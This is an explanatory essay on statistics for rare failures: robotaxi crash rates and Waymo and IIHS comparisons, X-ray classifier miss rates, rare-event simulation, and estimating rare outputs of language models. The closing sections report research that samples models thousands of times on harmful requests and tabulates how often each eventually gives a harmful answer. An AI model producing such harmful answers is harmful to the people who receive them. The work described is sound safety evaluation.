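An exact 95% confidence interval excludes the values of the miss rate p that would make the observed count very unlikely. For 10 misses in 100 cases, it runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If p were 4.9%, the probability of 10 or more misses would be 2.5%, and if p were 17.6%, the probability of 10 or fewer would be 2.5%. The earlier calculation used a miss rate of 10% and estimated 25 injured patients per million X-rays. Across this interval, the estimate ranges from 12 to 44, even if every other factor is exactly right.

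If the classifier misses none of the 100, the natural estimate is zero, which nobody should believe. The probability of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 100 collapsed lungs without a failure, the bound is about 3%. The rule puts the whole 5% error probability at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval, with 2.5% at each end, has an upper limit of about 3.7/n.

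A robotaxi has no natural number of trials. An analyst can divide m miles into n very short stretches, each with the same tiny crash probability, λm/n, where λ is the crash rate per mile. The probability of no crash at all is then (1 − λm/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λm) as the stretches get shorter. The whole binomial formula approaches the Poisson formula:

P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)ᵏ / k!

The rule of three applies here too, since e^(−λm) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/m. The table shows exact two-sided intervals for the expected number of failures, λm. Dividing an interval by the number of miles, m, gives an interval for the rate, λ.

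| Failures counted | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

### What the count takes for granted

These formulas depend on assumptions that a larger sample can't make true. One is that the counted cases resemble future ones. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of collapsed lungs already treated with a chest drain and 30% of untreated ones, and that 80% of the test cases have a drain, as in the images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. The miss rate in the test is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. With 10,000 collapsed lungs in the test, the interval would narrow to between 9.4% and 10.6%, but the classifier would still miss 30% of the untreated patients.

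The system must also stay the same, but retraining a network changes it. And someone must notice the failures. A count of crashes, for example, leaves out the times Waymo's cars passed school buses.

Both formulas also assume that failures are independent. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seemed to result. An interval calculated as if such crashes were independent is too narrow, because they had the same cause.

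### How much testing rare failures need

Makers of aircraft controls and nuclear reactor controls have traditionally had to show a failure probability between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to show this by running the software and counting failures, without looking inside. If a 10-hour mission fails with probability 1 in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. That is more than a million years for a single copy of the software, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. An estimate based on that one failure would still be very uncertain.

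Engineers normally fix bugs as they test software, so its failure rate should fall. Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could extrapolate this improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to find and fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

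Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an assessor who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. If the assessor starts out with no preference for any failure rate over another, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

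t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A robotaxi fleet with a million crash-free miles would therefore have an even chance of another million, but only a 1 in 11 chance of another ten million. Greater confidence would require evidence beyond the crash-free miles.

Human drivers set a less demanding standard for robotaxis. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, this is about one death in 3.7 million hours, roughly 2,700 times the rate that Butler and Finelli's target allows.

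Fatal crashes are rare, so testing how often they happen takes a lot of driving. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. With half the human death rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

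Estimating the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, an assessor needs to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on each side of a 95% interval. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers. After about 5 billion miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be expected to fall to the human rate, though chance could leave it above or below. An 80% chance of showing that the fleet is safer requires about 11 billion miles. These distances are so large because a 20% difference is small. A fleet that is 80% safer would have an 87% chance of being shown to be safer than human drivers within about 580 million miles, according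 to an exact Poisson calculation.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive self-driving cars far enough before release to prove them safe. Large fleets have since driven that far, but mostly with paying passengers on board, so the evidence came after the public had been exposed to the risk.

### Combining a test with earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows more than Littlewood and Strigini assumed. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier evidence with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which spreads their belief over all the possible failure rates, and updates it with each result. A whole prior is hard to justify because small differences in the belief given to high failure rates can change the answer a lot.

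Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor needs to commit only to a few statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Of the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

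Suppose that the highest acceptable failure rate is b, which is greater than ε, and that the assessor's confidence in ε is θ. After m miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, and the rest of the belief just above b, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The assessor's confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

θe^(−εm) / [θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−bm)].

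If b is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the death rate is no higher than ε needs about 76 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that it is no higher than b. That is far fewer than the 275 million needed under the rule of three. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs 300 million miles, and one who starts with 95% needs none, so the source of the initial confidence matters a great deal.

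The prior confidence θ has to come from evidence other than the miles driven, or the assessor counts those miles twice. For conventional software, that evidence might be a mathematical proof that covers part of the code. A robotaxi company could point to simulations, closed-track tests and the record of an earlier release. These support a high θ only if they resemble driving with the current software, and that resemblance is hard to judge for an opaque system.

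Even a single death can remove all of the initial confidence, because the least favourable prior can put all of θ on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the death disproves. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a lowest believable rate, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues do in applying the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

### What 271 million driverless miles show

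By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

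The rounded figure of 0.01 is based on only about three crashes. Waymo says that it had 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%, which implies about 58 crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The exact Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and dividing by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 per million miles. The true rate could be almost three times the estimate and would still be less than a sixth of the human benchmark.

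The same calculation for less serious crashes gives narrower intervals, because there are more of them to count.

| Crashes that caused | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 |
| An airbag to inflate in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
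| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |

The count of 3 may rise. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report before publishing. In June 2026, an SUV hit a stopped Waymo at high speed in Scottsdale, in the Phoenix area, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo's figure for Phoenix is consistent with only one serious crash, which is probably the one that killed a motorcyclist there in 2025, so the count probably omits the Scottsdale crash. Adding it would raise the upper limit from 0.032 to 0.038. The interval would reach the human rate only if Waymo had missed about 40 serious crashes.

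The rate of serious crashes has also stayed low as the fleet has grown. At the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 92%, which again implies that 3 occurred. So about 100 million more miles added none, apart from any still awaiting a police report. By the rule of three, those miles alone imply a rate below about 0.03 per million miles.

### An outside count

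Waymo chose the methods behind these figures, although it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), using crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 that NHTSA requires companies with automated cars to submit.

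The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The three researchers reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents. They then removed two incomplete reports and any incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. For each one, they judged from the written description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They counted the 159 incidents (22%) for which they answered "yes" or "maybe".

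Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. The team compared them with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers, who had covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The table gives exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's rates, calculated from the study's counts.

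| City | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 | 3% higher |

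The Austin result is based on two crashes, so the cars' true crash rate could be anywhere from much lower to much higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Estimates for each type of crash are similarly uncertain. Waymo's cars ran into the car in front of them 91% less often than human drivers did, but the study found only two such crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars collided with cyclists 19% more often than human drivers did, based on three crashes.

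Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

The study could not calculate a rate for any other company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that someone might have reported to the police, but without its mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a high or low rate. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, with separate figures for driving with and without a human supervisor. They also say that reading every description by hand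 will become impossible as fleets grow.

### What the data can show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. By June 2026, its cars had been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, described it as the first fatal US crash to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix, was slowing to enter a parking lot when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. The impact threw the rider in front of a second car. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal record, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour.

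Neither death looks like the Waymo's fault, but both belong in the comparison because the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect about six in 271.3 million miles. The interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which includes six. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, its cars would still be involved in two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. The data therefore suggest that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but don't establish it.

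The benchmark is also debatable. The IIHS figure covers whole urban areas, including fast roads where crashes are more often fatal, and Waymo's cars may do less of their driving on such roads. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, and covers all US roads. At that rate, an assessor would expect about three deaths, so a count of two would not be evidence of a difference.

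With the IIHS benchmark, the upper end of the interval would drop below the human rate at about 330 million miles if there were no further deaths, or at about 400 million if there were a third fatal crash. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, after the period covered by Waymo's data and outside the five cities.

### Choosing the human benchmark

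Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study is 1.27. The two use crash counts from different years, but much of the gap comes from two choices by Waymo. Waymo raises the human figure by nearly half to account for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. IIHS makes neither adjustment, and its area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo was not operating.

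Both of Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they change the result a lot. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its benchmark. IIHS left out minor Waymo incidents instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count, and found 76% fewer.

The unit of the benchmark matters too. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it must compare its rate with the rate for human-driven vehicles, which was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in the United States in 2022. Using the number of crashes instead, 1.9 per million miles, would make Waymo look almost twice as bad.

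The average driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A comparison with newer human-driven cars is a partial test, because those cars have better safety features. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving and found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent models.

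Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some miles and crashes. Waymo says it has driven too little on freeways to compare its record there, so the comparison covers only surface streets. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, as police data do for human drivers. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not yet qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The Waymo may have caused this crash, but Waymo's comparison would not include it.

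### Whether the evidence survives an update

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. The company pools them because smaller portions would give less certain results, and it notes that researchers also pool data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes to study the technology as a whole. The pooled data show how safe Waymo's service has been, but not the safety of the current version, which is what matters to a passenger.

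One month of use can be enough to show that a new release causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Between March and June 2026, Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have about 3.6 serious crashes over that distance, or 0.21 per million miles. If the release had none, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.18 per million miles.

A month without a serious crash is not enough to show that the release is as good as the one before. At Waymo's past rate, a month should bring about 0.2 serious crashes. If the update made them five times as frequent, the chance of seeing none in a month would still be 39%. Crashes that cause any injury are easier to monitor, because Waymo has about 11 a month and a doubling would probably show within weeks. But an update can make a rare failure more common without affecting the usual ones, as the school bus incidents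 illustrate.

Some of the old evidence arguably carries over to a new release. If dozens of releases in a row have had low crash rates, the company's way of building and checking software is probably good, and the next release probably will be too. This reasoning assumes that the process has stayed the same, rather than the system. Waymo approves new releases using tests of each release and a safety case, rather than its crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

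### When nobody learns the right answer

By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, an X-ray classifier can be tested faster than a car. They found that a system may be testable even to extreme standards if it receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A hospital can run years of stored images through a classifier in a short time. But they pointed out that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, and in medicine this is often the hardest part.

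A crash is usually obvious to the people in it, but a missed collapsed lung may go unnoticed because it heals on its own or the patient goes to another hospital. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and the classifier misses 50 of them, a miss rate of 10%. The hospital treats its radiologists' reports as the truth. If the radiologists find all 450 that the classifier flagged and 40 of the 50 that it missed, the hospital will calculate a miss rate of 40 / 490, or 8.2%. If the radiologists tend to miss the same small collapses as the classifier, and find only 20 of the 50, the calculated rate drops to 20 / 470, or 4.3%, even though the classifier still missed 50.

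Better information about each patient would solve this. A CT scan, for instance, shows small collapses that an X-ray can miss. But hospitals mostly scan patients already suspected of being ill. They rarely scan patients with a low score and a normal report, and the undetected failures are among those patients.

A hospital could scan a random sample of patients with low scores, but it would need a very large one. If 90,000 of the 100,000 images have low scores, the 50 missed collapses are 1 in every 1,800 of those images. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. By the rule of three, the hospital could then conclude only that fewer than 0.3% of low-scoring patients have a collapsed lung. There could therefore be up to 270 missed cases in addition to the 450 detected ones, a miss rate of as much as 37%.

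The hospital could instead test the classifier on patients whose diagnosis is already certain. To show a miss rate below 1%, the classifier would have to detect about 300 collapsed lungs in a row. If 1 in 200 X-rays shows a collapsed lung, finding that many would take about 60,000 X-rays, and the hospital takes 50,000 a year. Patients with a certain diagnosis also often have a large collapse or a drain already in place, so the test could again leave out the patients the classifier is most likely to miss.

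## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that happens once in a million trips will almost certainly not show up in a test of 10,000 trips, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing for even rarer failures quickly becomes impractical. Three statistical methods need far fewer tests. In importance sampling, the tester makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. In multilevel splitting, the tester divides the path to a failure into steps and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each step from the one before. In extreme value theory, the tester measures how close the system comes to failing and extrapolates from those measurements to estimate how often it will fail. All three can work on an opaque system, but because the mechanism is unknown, each requires an assumption about the system's failures.

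An invented example illustrates all three. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close in front of a robotaxi on 1 in 10,000 trips, and the car hits 1 in 100 of these pedestrians. The car therefore hits a pedestrian on 1 in a million trips. The tester has a simulator and knows from traffic data how often people step out, but doesn't know how often the car hits them.

### Importance sampling

In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, a pedestrian would step out about once, and the car would probably stop in time. The tester therefore changes the simulator so that a pedestrian steps out on half of all trips. The car then hits about 50 of the 5,000 pedestrians.

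Each crash must count for less than one, because the tester has made it more likely. Its weight is the probability of such a trip in normal traffic divided by its probability in the altered simulator, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is

(50 × 0.0002) / 10,000 = 0.000001,

or 1 in a million. The 95% interval for a count of 50 runs from 37 to 66, so the rate lies between about 0.74 and 1.32 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to be as precise.

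The general formula for n simulated trips is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a simulated trip, p is its probability in normal traffic, q is its probability in the altered simulator, and F is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as q is above zero for every trip that ends in a crash and could happen in normal traffic.

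The best possible q would produce only crashes, each in proportion to how often it happens in normal traffic. But to construct it, the tester would already have to know all the crashes. An engineer can work out from a car brake's design which conditions to make more common, but with a neural network the tester has to guess or search for them.

### Multilevel splitting

A tester who can't guess where the failures lie can let near misses lead the way. This requires a score, s, that rises as the system gets closer to failing, such as one based on the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian during a trip. The probability of reaching the score L*ₖ* at which the car crashes is a product of larger probabilities:

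P(s ≥ L*ₖ*) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L*ₖ* | s ≥ L*ₖ*₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given that". *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a version in which the results of each round determine the next level. For the robotaxi, the tester might simulate 1,000 ordinary trips and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. The tester then copies these until there are 1,000 trips again and changes each copy slightly, for example by having the pedestrian step out half a second later. The tester rejects any change that takes the gap back above the cut-off and accepts the others at rates that keep the traffic realistic. The next round again keeps the 100 trips with the smallest gaps.

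Each round reaches an event a tenth as likely as the last. If the gap shrinks to zero after six rounds, the crash probability is (1/10)⁶, or 1 in a million. The tester simulates thousands of trips instead of millions, but assumes that every kind of crash follows a series of increasingly close calls.

### Extreme value theory

The tester can also stop before the first crash and extrapolate. Suppose the gap is less than 2 metres on 1 in 100 trips, less than 1.5 metres on 1 in 1,000, and less than 1 metre on 1 in 10,000. Each half-metre reduction makes the event ten times rarer. If that continues, the gap will reach zero on 1 in a million trips.

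Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect such regularity. For a wide range of distributions, the scores above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(s > x | s > u) ≈ [1 + γ(x − u) / σ]^(−1/γ).

The scale σ determines how quickly high scores become rarer, and the shape γ determines whether that decline slows down or speeds up. As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ), which gives the steady tenfold drop in the example. With the same σ, a γ of 0.1 would raise the estimate from 1 in a million to about 15 in a million, while a γ of −0.1 would lower it to about 1 in 10 trillion. A test of 10,000 trips would hardly be enough to distinguish these values of γ, because it would include only about 100 gaps under 2 metres, which gives γ a standard error of about 0.1.

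Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, checked the method on a network they had trained to price financial contracts. They fitted the formula to the 270 largest errors in a test of 100,000 contracts, and repeated this on 100 such tests. The estimates were accurate for errors that occur in 0.01% to 0.25% of cases, but unreliable for rarer ones. Errors that occur in 0.01% of cases appear about ten times in a test of 100,000 contracts, so in this experiment the method became unreliable for errors still common enough to appear in the test.

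### A failure without near misses

Now suppose the robotaxi also doesn't recognise people carrying large mirrors, and hits such a person once in every 100,000 trips. There are no near misses with them, because the car never reacts to them. The true crash rate is now 11 in a million trips.

In the importance sampling test, people with mirrors still appear at their natural rate, on the half of the trips where nobody else steps out. There is a 95% chance that none appears in 10,000 trips. The estimate then stays at 1 in a million, and its interval of 0.74 to 1.32 in a million doesn't show that it is too low. If one does appear, the crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million. The estimate is still unbiased, because its average over many repetitions would be 11 in a million, but a single test will almost never give a figure close to that average.

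Multilevel splitting would probably fail too. The first 1,000 trips have only a 1% chance of including a mirror, and making small changes to trips with close calls will hardly ever add one. Extreme value theory uses 10,000 ordinary trips, which have a 90% chance of including no mirror. If there is no mirror, all the measured gaps involve other pedestrians, and the line still gives an estimate of 1 in a million.

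Nothing in the surrounding cases points to the failure, so the search doesn't find it, and it doesn't fit the smooth tail of the scores. Someone who knew how the car recognises people might have foreseen the problem and added mirrors to the test.

### Accelerated driving tests

The best-known use of importance sampling for self-driving cars is in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car under test. Most vehicles behaved as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. They rewarded the network for making the estimated crash rate more precise, and left out of its training the moments when no crash was likely, which made up more than 99% of the data.

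In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Accelerated testing needed about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The team also ran 234 million ordinary drives to check the result directly, which few studies of rare failures do. The car crashed on 1.58 in 10 million of these drives and on 3.21 in 1,000 of the accelerated ones. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test.

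The team then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The team reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. Ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million drives on each.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from the same research group, meant for outside assessors who know nothing about a car's software. To choose the dangerous moments, the researchers multiply the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make by the chance that it would cause a crash, and add up the results for that vehicle. They then make dangerous manoeuvres more common for the vehicle with the highest total.

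The assessor can't calculate the chance of a crash for opaque driving software, so Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver instead. The test therefore concentrates on moments that would be dangerous for a person, and it may hardly ever create situations where the software fails but a person would have no trouble. This may matter in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

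*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accelerated test of Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving system. The system had 3.01 simulated crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a failure that the team had not known about and that the developers then fixed. But a car that crashes this often doesn't need an accelerated test, because an ordinary simulation of 33,000 miles would show about 100 crashes. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for a car as safe as Waymo's.

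Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a driving exam covering 14 skills, and it passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases. It passed all 36 cases of another vehicle cutting in, which under the exam's rules certifies that skill with 95% confidence. That figure depends on another form of the smoothness assumption, that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Feng Guo, a data scientist quoted in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), says the challenge is to choose cases that represent every scenario a car could encounter.

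### From the simulator to the road

When Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, they mean that on average it equals the crash rate in their ordinary simulation. The rate on real roads can differ for several reasons. It is the sum, over all situations x, of how often each one arises and how often the car then crashes:

crash rate = Σ p(x) × f(x).

A simulator can have the wrong p, for example if people step out on 1 in 5,000 real trips instead of 1 in 10,000. The true rate in the first example would then be 2 in a million, well outside the interval of 0.74 to 1.32. More simulation would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The simulator can also have the wrong f, for example if its simulated rain doesn't interfere with the car's cameras the way real rain does.

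Some situations may be missing from the simulator. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes driving scenarios in six layers, but their tests mainly varied two, the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They left weather for later work. If the simulator can't produce a type of crash, the assessor has to estimate its rate from real driving. After a million real miles without such a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per million miles, which has to be added to the simulated rate.

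Assessors can check a simulator against events that are common enough to count on the road. In the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, human-driven cars crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. However, the method includes adjusting how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes match real statistics. The agreement therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but not that the simulator can predict a rate nobody has measured, such as the crash rate of a new self-driving car.

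### Rare outputs of language models

People also ask language models medical questions. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in one answer per million and receives a million medical questions a day, it will give about one such answer a day. A test of a few thousand questions would probably not reveal the problem.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested how well the probabilities of rare outputs can be estimated. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. For each combination of model and input type, they picked 256 tokens whose probability of being the model's next token was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They approximated the true probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation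 method only 65,536 runs. The approximations are uncertain at the low end, because an output with a probability of 1 in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They calculated which changes to the input would make the target token more likely, then sampled more inputs of that kind. The other two extrapolated from numbers inside the network. The better one split the numbers just before the output into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently.

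Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. The simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. However, importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is practically impossible, but anyone who knows what the function does can treat its output as random and put the probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes deriving estimates from a network's internal structure.

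The experiment was also far simpler than real use. Its inputs were tokens drawn independently of one another. The failure was always a single token, while a dangerous medical answer usually takes several sentences.

### Scoring the estimates

To compare methods, researchers need a penalty for wrong estimates. The squared difference is unsuitable, because 1 in a million and 1 in a billion are both so close to zero that confusing them would cost almost nothing. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that depends on the ratio of the true probability t to the estimate e:

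penalty = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gives zero when the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting every method's estimates to fit the true probabilities. A hospital couldn't do that because it wouldn't know the true probability.

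Parulekar and Liu proposed a penalty that stays finite at zero:

penalty = ∫ₜᵉ (z − t) × (z + ε)^(−α) dz.

The small number ε keeps the formula from becoming infinite, and α determines how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate. The two count about equally at α = 1.5, and setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the formula Wu and Hilton used.

Multilevel splitting can also search over the numbers inside the network instead of its input. This gives fewer estimates of zero, because these numbers can change smoothly, whereas text cannot. But the search may reach combinations that no real text would produce, so the method needs a model of which combinations are realistic. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to errors in that model.

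The best method depended on the penalty. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and was about level with Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation on the two-layer model. With α = 2, that extrapolation had a lower penalty than multilevel splitting because the extrapolation tended to overestimate. A hospital deciding whether to let a model answer patients might prefer the less accurate method, since an underestimate could lead to deaths, while the hospital could deal with an overestimate by doing some extra checking.

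### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for the same input, but chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. A chatbot can therefore answer the same question safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. They first took each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 random ones.

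| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer | After 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

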